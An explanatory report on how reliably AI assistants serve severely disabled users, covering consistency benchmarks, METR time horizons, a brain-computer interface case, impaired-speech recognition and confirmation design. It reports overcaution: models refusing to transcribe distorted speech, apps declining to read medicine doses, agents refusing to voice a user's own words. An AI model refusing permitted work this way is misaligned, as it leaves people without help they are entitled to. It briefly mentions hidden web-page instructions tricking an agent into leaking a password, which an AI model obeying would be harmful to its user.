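The incomplete assistant scores higher on both outcome consistency and pass^5, and there is a good argument for ranking it higher. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent that succeeds on a fixed set of tasks "far more manageable" than one that fails unpredictably at the same rate. A family can find the gap in the first week and fill it. If the tenth task is playing podcasts, the user gives up podcasts and can depend on the assistant for everything else.

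If the tenth task is calling the carer, the incomplete assistant is worse for a user who has no other way to call. He can never get through, whereas with the erratic assistant he gets through nine times in ten at the first attempt and nearly always by the third. (Giving him a buzzer would reverse the comparison again, because calling the carer would then no longer depend on the assistant.)

An assistant that fails every time gets a perfect score under the consistency formula. Testers should therefore read that score together with coverage of essential tasks. Essential tasks are those the person cannot do any other way, and coverage is the share of them that the assistant performs reliably enough. How reliable it has to be depends on the task. Needing three tries to turn off a light is a nuisance, but someone whose airway needs clearing may not have time for three tries. Coverage also has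 to count each essential task once, however rarely it comes up, because a call for help may be one request in a thousand and would barely affect an average weighted by use.

Real systems mix the two patterns. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where retrying would have helped.

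### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total. They took their framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not treat reliability as a single number.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Ran every task five times |
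| Robustness | Whether an agent still succeeds after faults, format changes and rewording | Injected faults with probability 0.2, changed names and data formats, and used five paraphrases of each instruction |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the breach is | Used a language model to find and grade violations |

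Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26. Neither benchmark tests controlling a home, calling for help or speaking on someone's behalf.

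Outcome consistency was low in every model. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another attempt, even when the temperature was set to zero, as it was wherever the provider allowed it. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. The remaining variation came from sources such as arithmetic rounding and server load, which users cannot see or control.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs. The amount of computation agents used on the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA. If this makes delays vary too, blind users would find it hard to tell a slow run from a stalled one.

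Rewording instructions caused more trouble than technical faults. Most models lost little accuracy when a tool failed or a data format changed, but they varied widely in how well they handled paraphrased instructions, and the latest models were only modestly better. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases to sound natural, so they probably did not include the clipped phrases of someone who types with their eyes and leaves out every word they can. The drop in accuracy could be larger for those users.

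The good result on faults is also less reassuring than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate with faults by the success rate without them and cap the result at 1, so an agent that fails half its tasks in both conditions gets the maximum score. A fault with a probability of 0.2 is also likely to be gone at the next attempt. If the faults are independent, three in a row happen less than once in a hundred times, whereas a fault with a lasting cause would persist across retries. The injected faults also affected only the tools, so the agent was still running and could work around them, which it could not do in a service outage.

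The results on predictability depend on the difference between calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its reported confidence which answers are more likely to be wrong.

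Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the property that the blind person with the medicine label needs, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agents also gave their ratings only after finishing a task, so a user can't use them to find out before the carer leaves that tonight's call is likely to fail.

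Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and attempts to get round the airline's policies. An agent that did nothing would break none of these rules, but its inaction would hurt someone who cannot do the task another way. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. Averaging would also hide a rare failure to call for help.

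They also recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews the output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with suggested code, can catch errors, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". This reasoning assumes that the person can do the remaining 10%. A paralysed man can review every action his assistant takes and see at once that the bed has not moved, but he still can't move it himself. The reliability he needs therefore depends on his fallbacks at least as much as on the assistant's autonomy.

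### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Most requests to a bedside assistant are easier than GAIA tasks, so a model that is inconsistent on GAIA could still handle simple requests almost perfectly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

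According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the exam's questions come in families of four: an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The strictest score counts a family only if the model is consistently right across repeated tries and the variants.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. On the strict score they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra). When one success in several tries was enough, all five reached 100%, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

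Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. This is a bigger problem for blind users who rely on image descriptions than for the man with 40 spoken commands, most of which involve no pictures.

The figures probably overstate how often an ordinary request fails, because Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots. They kept a question only if at least one of five models available in mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. A blind person's daily requests aren't selected this way, so 86% is not a good estimate of the chance that an app reads the post correctly. The gap between the single-try score and the strict score is more informative, since both scores come from the same questions. A developer who published only the single-try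 score would leave that gap out.

Kelly and colleagues also limit "reliability" to whether the model's answers are correct and exclude the stability of the service. A model could score 100% on their exam and still be unavailable when someone needs it.

### A threshold of 50%

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its headline figure is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

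A 50% threshold makes sense for tracking progress because it is the easiest point on the curve to measure, but a person can't depend on a system that fails half the time. METR also calculates horizons at 80%, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reported when GPT-5 came out that its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%.

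The long horizons are also very uncertain. After METR corrected a statistical error in March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the exact number literally because the test contains few tasks that long.

The newest 80% figures come from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks with what benchmark trends predict. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

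Naam compares these with a predicted 26.7 hours, which METR did not measure but which was reconstructed from models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities. The internal figures have problems too. One objection Naam discusses is that some tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the measured horizon however good the agent was. Still, the difference between minutes and hours is large, and it suggests that results on tidy benchmark tasks carry over poorly to messy ones.

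Even an 80% success rate is far below what a user with no fallback needs. At that rate, the man making 40 requests a day would average eight failures a day. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Calculating a 99% horizon from the published figures does not work either. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success rates against task length. If the curve uses the logarithm of task length, the two published horizons fix the rest of it:

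99% horizon = 50% horizon × (80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon)^3.31

For GPT-5 this gives about 29 seconds, and for Opus 4.6, using the February estimates, about 9 seconds. Opus 4.6 was well ahead at both 50% and 80%, so it is unlikely to have been three times worse at 99%. Small errors in the measured part of the curve probably become huge when the curve is extended to 99%. The practical alternative is to directly measure the success rate on each short task a person depends on, such as placing a call.

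### Will better models close the gap?

One objection is that this problem will go away as models improve, because a nearly perfect model must also be nearly consistent. If a system's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% success, the score of the erratic assistant described above, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They add that this will probably remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This second point is weak for the people discussed here, because the tasks they need done, such as switching off a bedroom light, don't get harder every year as benchmarks do. A model could look equally unreliable on each new benchmark while steadily improving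 at everything one person asks of it.

There is some evidence that this is happening. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the gap between a model's best and worst results on the same families ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models, and the strongest models had small gaps. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success and expects the same at higher thresholds. The models Rabanser and colleagues tested are also older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so their results do not directly describe the best assistants available at the end of 2026.

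They acknowledge other limits to their study. They used two benchmarks and tested each with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. A scaffold that checked its own work might have been more reliable. They also set the temperature to zero, whereas agents in ordinary use may run with more randomness and so be less consistent than the study suggests. The cleaned τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score.

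Even so, their main result suggests that reliability does not automatically improve with capability. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following got better over the same period, so progress is possible. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have been training for those two and not for consistency, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to confirm this.

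Results from late 2026 show that ability is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for agents doing the company's own research. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and only about 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees. These jobs are difficult, so the results are little help in estimating how often an assistant will fail to place a call. For easy tasks, the best evidence is still *Humanity's First Exam*, where the top model failed about one family in 13 under the strict score.

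Better models will probably keep reducing random failures, the r in the formula for retries, but some of the lasting causes of failure, c, lie outside the model. A more capable assistant might have noticed that Kristin Neva's phone went to voicemail and tried the kitchen speaker at full volume without being asked, which would have removed one lasting cause. It could not have done this with the internet connection down.

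A better model also doesn't shorten the wait when something fails. If the man with 40 requests a day moves from a 99% assistant to a 99.9% one, his days with at least one failure fall from about 121 a year to about 14. That is a great improvement, but if the assistant fails to turn off the light at eleven one night, he still has to wait until his carer comes at seven.

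## Giving commands and checking results

Most of the tests in the last section begin with a written instruction that reaches the model exactly as the tester wrote it. A user at home may have to go through five steps: giving a command, checking how the assistant interpreted it, correcting any mistake, confirming the command, and stopping the action if it goes wrong. Someone who has little movement or speech, or who cannot see the screen, can get stuck at any of these steps.

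| Step | What it takes from someone who selects by gaze | What it takes from someone who cannot see the screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the command | A calibrated eye tracker in range, and a steady look at each letter or button | Speech or a keyboard, and controls that a screen reader can name |
| See what the assistant understood | Reading the same screen that takes the commands | Listening to a read-back |
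| Correct it | Several more selections, sometimes for a single word | Knowing that something is wrong in the first place |
| Confirm it | At least one more selection | A prompt that states exactly what is about to happen |
| Stop it | Reaching a stop button in time | Noticing that an action is under way |

### Casey Harrell's brain-computer interface

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of one person going through these steps every day. It describes nearly two years of home use by Casey Harrell, who has ALS and cannot reliably move his mouth or hands. In 2023, a neurosurgeon implanted four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, computers turn the signals from the electrodes into text, which a synthetic version of his voice can read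 aloud.

At first, Harrell could use the system only when a researcher was there, two to four times a week. From day 281 after the implant his carers could start it themselves, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By day 678 he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at about 56 words a minute. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023) had earlier reported that a speech BCI worked for three months without recalibration in one person with ALS, who used it to give commands to devices rather than for conversation.

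*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how Harrell controls the system. It detects when he is trying to speak and shows the words as it decodes them. He ends the sentence by choosing "Done" or by waiting six seconds. Then he rates the sentence and can correct it, play it aloud or send it to his own computer as typing. He usually presses these buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second.

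### What 92% means

Harrell rated 92.3% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. The system got 53.3% exactly right, he corrected another 12.9%, and 26.1% stayed mostly correct. About a third of his sentences therefore still had at least one mistake. The 7.7% that were worse than mostly correct amount to about 32 sentences per day of use.

"Mostly correct" is a generous category. In a questionnaire in Card and colleagues' supplement, Harrell says he uses it when at least two thirds of the words are right, so a ten-word sentence with three wrong words would pass. One sentence he rated this way was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". In conversation, a listener can often guess the meaning or ask. An agent acting on the sentence might not ask, and a single wrong word, such as "left" instead of "right", could lead a carer to turn him the wrong way in bed. For instructions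 like that, the better figure is 66%, the share of sentences that ended up exactly right.

The results were better when researchers gave him sentences to copy. Word accuracy was over 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5% when he mouthed the words silently, at about 50. He came to prefer silent speech because it tired him less. These figures count words and his ratings count sentences, so they need converting before anyone can compare them. His sentences averaged 10.7 words. If each word had a 96.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, then

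chance that a whole sentence is right = 0.965^10.7 ≈ 68%

In daily use the share was 53.3%. The true gap is probably wider, because errors cluster and sentences vary in length, which both raise the expected share above 68%. Part of the gap comes from the older software versions Harrell used for many of the sentences. Card and colleagues also acknowledge, in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, that accuracy was not consistently as high in independent conversation as in prompted sessions.

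The researchers could not measure the gap directly, because only Harrell knew what he had meant to say. They asked him to count even a difference like "cat" versus "cats" as an error, and he estimated that he pressed the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences. He had a reason to be careful, since the system retrained itself on the sentences he marked correct, which made his checking unpaid maintenance work as well.

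### The sentences that nobody rated

Harrell turns the rating step off three or four times a week, when he moves his chair out of the eye tracker's range or wants to be able to talk very quickly in an emergency. He thinks this affects less than 1% of his sentences, so it hardly changes the 92%, but the ratings leave out the sentences for which a failure would matter most. The same would happen with any assistant that asks its users for feedback, because someone who needs their airway cleared will not stop to rate it.

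Harrell says the decoder also does worse on sentences of about three words or fewer, because it has less context. He attributes most of his completely incorrect sentences, though, to his "obsession" with finding the exact right word. Calls for help tend to be short. Peracha and colleagues added a horn button to the screen so that Harrell can get someone's attention without words. This is a sensible response, but the button depends on the same computers.

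The system also produced sentences that Harrell never intended, because it sometimes detected speech while he was dozing and decoded nonsense. Card and colleagues counted 3,714 of these sentences, which they identified by the absence of eye-tracking data for at least two minutes. Five or more occurred on 37% of days. They did no harm as text on a screen, but an agent that carried out every decoded sentence would have acted on them.

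### The cost of correcting a mistake

In the first version of the interface, Harrell had to repeat the whole sentence if one word was wrong. This was impractical, so Peracha and colleagues built three correction screens. The first offered alternative sentences. The second added alternative words on a separate screen. The third put both on one screen, let him add or delete words, and gave him a keyboard for anything not suggested.

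Across the three versions, the average time he spent on a correction rose from 19 to 34 to 62 seconds, while the share of sentences he got completely right went from 40% to 41% to 59%. He speaks 56 words a minute, so an average sentence takes him about 11 seconds to say. Correcting one in the latest version takes more than five times as long.

A developer who measured only speed would have kept the first screen. Harrell was willing to spend the extra time when accuracy mattered, such as in a report, and skip it in conversation. He made 91% of his successful corrections by replacing single words, which took 46 seconds each on average, and the other 9% by choosing a whole alternative sentence, which took 18 seconds. If those averages hold for all 23,566 sentences he corrected, he spent about 285 hours on successful corrections alone, though he typically changed only one or two words per sentence.

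### Carers, bugs and eye tracking

Harrell's "independent" use depends on carers, who spend about 20 minutes a day connecting the equipment and starting the computers. He can then use the system for up to 19 hours without further help. In Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he describes the "unpaid labor" of his wife, who starts the computers, cleans the skin around the connectors on his head and plugs in the cables. He then calibrates the system for about five minutes. If she were ill and no other trained carer were free, he could not use even a perfect decoder that day. Card and colleagues did not collect the carers' views because the carers were not enrolled in the trial.

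On day 412, the researchers found and fixed a major bug in the software that recalibrates the speech decoder in the background, and accuracy in daily use rose immediately. By then, Harrell had been using the system without researchers present for more than four months. Card and colleagues do not say when the bug appeared, but while it lasted, he would have seen only more wrong words. He could reasonably have blamed them on his disease or on fatigue, which does affect the decoder. Developers need a regular test with known sentences to determine whether errors come from a faulty update or the user's fatigue.

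The reviewers also asked how much the system depends on eye tracking, which often fails in late-stage ALS. Card and colleagues replied that Harrell can operate everything with a cursor controlled by his brain signals, but prefers to use gaze for the interface. On a grid of large squares, gaze control scored higher than the neural cursor (2.59 against 1.67 bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy), but on squares about three quarters of an inch wide, the neural cursor scored more than three times as high as gaze (2.90 against 0.80).

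That gives Harrell a backup, but he could not start a recalibration of the eye tracker himself until day 364, or use the neural cursor in the BCI's own menus until day 486. In a video from day 874, he still turns the cursor on with his gaze. If the eye tracker fails while the cursor is off, he may need a carer to switch it on with a mouse, an option the researchers added on day 563. A tester could check this in a minute by covering the eye tracker and asking him to carry on.

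Harrell's case shows that someone with severe paralysis can give, check and correct commands at home for most of the day, for nearly two years. It doesn't show how many other people could do the same. Harrell had a skilled team that spoke to him twice a week and kept changing the software at his request. He also kept good control of his eyes throughout.

His results also don't give the system's availability, the share of time it works. He used it on 364 of the 397 days after independent use began. The researchers treated his reasons for not using it on the other 33 as private, so nobody can separate the days he was travelling from any when it was broken.

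### Recognising impaired speech

Most people with impaired speech talk to ordinary assistants through a microphone. Many have dysarthria, a difficulty controlling the speech muscles that can make speech slurred, slow or weak. Researchers usually report the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. The character error rate counts letters instead of words.

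Average error rates have fallen quickly. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, records the speech of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best team in the project's first contest reached a word error rate of 8.11%. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, the baseline on the project's contest page, had scored 17.82%.

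The second contest, which the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced for a leading machine learning conference, has more varied speech and a separate track for live recognition. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, report a word error rate of 11.69% for their best entry, compared with 21.53% for the organisers' baseline. Their rate is higher than the winning rate in the first contest, but this does not mean that recognition got worse, because the speakers are different. On ordinary processors, their faster entries in the live track showed the first word about 0.4 seconds after the person began to speak and the final text about half a second after they finished, so a user could see a mistake almost at once.

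The averages are much less encouraging when researchers break them down by severity:

| Study | What it measured | Mildest group | Middle groups | Most severe group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Character errors on new sentences from new speakers, after training on impaired speech | 1.9% | 4.0% and 10.9% | 30.6% |
| Moure and colleagues | Word errors for the recogniser with the best average, without such training | 4.4% | 11.3%, 35.7% and 47.7% | 73.6% (ten recordings) |
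| Alsayegh and Masood | Word errors for the best of eight commercial services at each level | 0.9% | 17.7% | 51.8% |

The rows are not comparable because each study grouped speakers differently. Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by how poorly Whisper transcribed their speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' ratings, and *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) used the labels that came with recordings of eight speakers. But error rates rise steeply in all three studies.

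An average error rate depends heavily on who is in the sample. In Moure and colleagues' data, 86% of the 11,218 recordings come from the two mildest levels and only 152 recordings come from the two most severe. The recogniser's average word error rate of 13.4% mainly reflects people whose speech is fairly easy to follow. If the recogniser became useless for everyone in the two most severe groups, the average would rise by less than one percentage point.

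Even a severity group can be too broad, because someone choosing an assistant needs to know how well it recognises their own speech. Two of the speakers Alsayegh and Masood tested were in the severe group, but the services' average word error rate was 49.3% for one and 77.5% for the other. The two did not read identical sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

If 4.4% of words are wrong and errors are independent, a five-word command comes through intact roughly 80% of the time. If 47.7% are wrong, that falls to roughly 4%. The 4% figure is too pessimistic because real errors cluster, and an assistant can often act correctly on a command with a wrong word in it. But asking again may not help much, because the cause of the error will probably persist.

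Training on impaired speech reduces errors, and it helped most where errors were highest. In the most severe group, Nguyen and colleagues cut character errors on new sentences from 51.9% to 30.6%. They do not know whether a system with that error rate is usable in practice, and they advise using such systems to support human communication partners, not to replace them. That advice is hard for a user with no fallback to follow when nobody else is there.

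Familiar sentences are much easier. For new speakers, the error rate was 2.58% on sentences that other people had recorded for the training data, and 6.42% on sentences that were new to the system. When the same speaker had recorded the same sentence in training, it fell to 0.75%. Among the 30 speakers with the most errors, it was 5.84% on their own recorded sentences and 29.03% on new ones. (Choosing the speakers by their errors exaggerates that contrast, and the recordings came from the same sessions.)

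A contest that reuses its training sentences will therefore make a system look better than it is for free conversation. But the man who makes 40 requests a day mostly repeats the same ones. If he recorded each of them a few times, an assistant might learn to recognise them well even if his speech is severely impaired. Nguyen and colleagues suggest such recordings but have not tested the idea. He would still be stuck the first time he had to say something unusual, such as that there is smoke in the hall.

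Some of these tests omit the shortest commands. Alsayegh and Masood left out everything under three words, including "yes", "no" and "stop", because they wanted to study connected speech. They point out that one-word commands are common in smart homes and need a separate test. When an agent is doing the wrong thing, "stop" is the command a user needs most.

Moure and colleagues found that some newer models that take in both sound and text responded to badly distorted speech with fragments of German or Chinese, or with an apology and a refusal. One model refused about 24% of recordings until the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. Telling the models the speaker's diagnosis did not make the transcripts noticeably better, and often made them worse. However, Alsayegh and Masood found that a plain instruction to transcribe the English word for word cut GPT-4o's error rate on severely impaired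 speech from 60.1% to about 53%, mainly by stopping it from switching to other languages.

### Checking an answer without seeing

Harrell can at least read the system's version of what he said, but a blind person who asks what a label says has nothing to compare the answer with. In *Position* (2026), Hu, Yan and colleagues drew 778 examples of assistance tasks from 417 publications about blind and low-vision people. Reading was the largest category, with 293 examples, followed by getting around safely, with 253. They argue that developers build AI agents on three assumptions that do not hold for these tasks.

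The first assumption is that users can check the output, usually by looking. The second is that they can see mistakes and fix them by trying again, which isn't safe when crossing a road or taking medicine. The third is that the user and the agent see the same surroundings, but a blind user relies on the agent to describe them. Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to hold back, ask for better evidence or decline to act, and that testers should score this ability.

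Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which blind people tried ChatGPT's live video chat. The chat was more reliable when the scene was still than when things were moving, and it misjudged where things were and sometimes made things up. Its answers are also harder to check when things are moving. A user can ask about a tin on the kitchen table again from another angle, but a gap in traffic has gone before they can ask a second time.

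A blind user can check an answer by asking another person, using a second tool, or turning the packet and taking a new photo. Taking a new photo is better than repeating the question about the same one, because any blurred digit in the old photo will still be blurred. Agreement between two apps is reassuring only if they are likely to make different mistakes. These checks don't help someone who has no reason to suspect the answer.

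Hu and colleagues propose new measures for two tasks:

| Task | Usual measures | Proposed measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | Success in arriving, length of the route, travel time | How often an instruction is unsafe; whether the agent becomes cautious when the evidence is poor; how often the user gets back on course after an error; delay of instructions; whether confidence matches accuracy |
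| Medicine labels | Accuracy of the text and of answers about it | Accuracy on critical fields such as the dose; how often the agent invents critical information; whether it declines at the right times; how often a new photo solves the problem |

The change matters because the usual scores weight all words equally. An app that misreads one word on a 200-word leaflet has a word accuracy of 99.5%, but if that word is the dose, the app has failed to give the person the one thing they needed.

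Two numbers measure whether an app declines to answer at the right times. Abstention precision is the share of its refusals that were justified, and abstention recall is the share of unreadable labels on which it refused. Both are needed because an app that always declined would have perfect recall but never read a label. If 100 of 1,000 label photos are too blurred to read, an app that declines on 150 photos, including 90 of the blurred ones, has a recall of 90% and a precision of 60%. It guessed at 10 unreadable labels and refused to read 60 readable ones.

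Recall gets most of the attention in safety arguments, but an unnecessary refusal does far more harm when the user has no other way to read the label. Hu and colleagues recommend that an app that cannot verify the dose refer the user to a pharmacist. That is good advice when a pharmacy is open, but at two in the morning it may leave a person with a fever to choose between taking the medicine without knowing the dose and waiting until the pharmacy opens. The proposed measures would simply count the refusal as correct, so they should also include how long the person took to find out the dose by any means.

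*Position* presents an argument and a design framework, which Hu and colleagues have not yet tried in use. Their examples come from published research, which may not match what blind people need day to day. In reply to the objection that more capable general agents will solve these problems, they argue that a more fluent and confident agent's mistakes can be harder to notice, so progress in general ability could make undetected errors worse. But I would also expect more capable agents to make fewer errors, and testers could measure which effect is larger.

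### When an assistant should ask first

Hu and colleagues describe agents that ask too little, such as one that books a ride to an unverified address, and agents that ask too much about trivial tasks. Someone who selects by gaze pays for both kinds of mistake. A simple rule helps to find the balance. If e is the chance that the assistant has misunderstood, a confirmation that takes one selection saves effort only when

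e × (number of selections needed to undo the mistake) > 1

If confirming a command takes one selection and the assistant has a 5% chance of misunderstanding it, asking first is worthwhile only when undoing a mistake would take more than 20 selections. If the assistant turns off the wrong light, turning it back on takes one or two, so the assistant should act without asking. The threshold is the same for a person who scans with a switch, because confirming and undoing both take them much longer.

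Many mistakes do more than waste effort. A message to the wrong person cannot be unsent, and a wrong payment loses money. If the assistant mishears a paralysed man and lowers his bed flat, he may be unable to breathe comfortably or reach his screen to raise the bed again. In such cases, a confirmation is worth the second or ten seconds it takes. Harrell's 3,714 accidental "sentences" are another good reason to ask, at least before the assistant sends anything out of the room or spends money.

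But a confirmation can also fail. Suppose an assistant places a call correctly 99.9% of the time, and the user can't complete the confirmation one time in 50, because the eye tracker has lost track of his eyes or his voice has gone. The calls then succeed only 97.9% of the time, and most of the failures come from the safety feature. A failed call is a nuisance for a user who can walk to a telephone, but it could be fatal for someone who is calling a carer because he can't breathe.

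The assistant's default when it gets no reply should therefore depend on the action. It should not make a payment without an answer, but it should place a call for help unless the user cancels it within a few seconds. A false alarm wakes the carer for nothing, and if that happened every night she might start to ignore the calls, so this default needs a test with real users too. For a blind user, the prompt also has to read back the details so that the user can notice a mistake, for example by asking "Send 40 pounds to Anna Reed?" instead of "Shall I continue?"

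### Passwords, payments and CAPTCHAs

In a takeover request, the agent stops and the user must do a whole step by hand, which is much more work than approving an action. At its release in January 2025, OpenAI's browser agent Operator was trained to hand control back to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

There are good reasons to leave passwords, payments and CAPTCHAs to the user. A model that never handles a password cannot leak it, and a web page with hidden instructions cannot trick the model into typing it somewhere else. A user who enters a payment personally clearly meant to make it. A CAPTCHA is meant to check that a human is present, so an agent that solved it would defeat its purpose.

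All of this assumes that the user can see and has working hands. Harrell's speech decoder was little use for passwords because it predicts likely words, and a good password is hard to predict. From day 565, he could type passwords on an on-screen keyboard with his gaze or the neural cursor. At half a second to a second per key, a 12-character password takes 6 to 12 seconds of steady looking, plus the time to find each key. If he hits the wrong key 2% of the time, he enters the whole password correctly on only 78% of tries. Websites usually show the characters as dots, so he would not see which one was wrong, and several failed attempts may lock the account.

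Entering the password takes far longer with a switch. On a six-by-six grid that highlights one row per second, then one square per second, an average character takes about seven seconds and the password takes 84 seconds, if nothing goes wrong. The site may have timed out by then. Judging by Harrell's results on the finer grid, a picture CAPTCHA with small squares would be hard to complete by gaze. A blind person cannot complete it unless the site offers an alternative.

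A success rate can hide steps that the user has to do by hand, such as typing a password. Suppose an agent completes 90% of shopping tasks, but the user has to take over for a step in a third of those completed tasks. For someone who cannot do that step by hand, the agent completes 60%. A tester who takes over whenever the agent asks would not notice the difference.

Removing takeovers altogether would take away protection that disabled users need as much as anyone. But some of the work takeovers require of the user can be done in other ways. A password manager can fill in the login without showing the password to the model. The user can approve a shop and a weekly spending limit in advance, so that a hijacked agent can lose only a small amount. Both are better than the usual workaround of giving a carer the password, which leaves the task to the carer and takes away the user's privacy.

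It also matters when an agent finds out that a task needs someone's help. If it first opens the pharmacy's website at eleven at night and finds a login page, the order may have to wait until morning. If it opens the site at six, while the carer is still in the room, the user can get help with the login and place the order alone later.

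## Refusals, content filters and account bans

An assistant can understand a command and still not carry it out because its developer's rules forbid it. For the user, the task goes undone, just as it would after a crash. Asking again often fails because the rule still applies, and someone who types with their eyes may need minutes to reword a request. But a developer can fix a bad rule without making the assistant more capable.

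Developers' rules and training can leave a user without help in five ways:

| What happens | Example | What the user then needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to inform | An app will not read out the dose on a medicine label | Someone or something else to read it |
| Refusing to act | An agent will not order a repeat prescription | Another way to place the order |
| Refusing to voice | A speech device will not speak a sentence that its user typed | Another way to say it |
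| Giving unusable help | An assistant tells a paralysed man with a stiff back to stand up and stretch | Advice that fits his body |
| Closing the account | A company suspends a user for breaking its rules | Another way to do everything the account did |

Unusable help is not strictly a refusal, and an ordinary test might well count it as a success. Closing an account does the most damage, because the person loses every use of the assistant at once. For that user, it is like an outage or a model being withdrawn.

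### When the words belong to the user

Refusing to voice a sentence differs from other refusals because the sentence is the user's own speech. A user can still write a rude birthday poem after a chatbot declines to, but a speech device that won't speak what its user has typed stops that person from saying it. Telephone companies, which also carry their customers' own speech, do not cut them off for swearing at someone.

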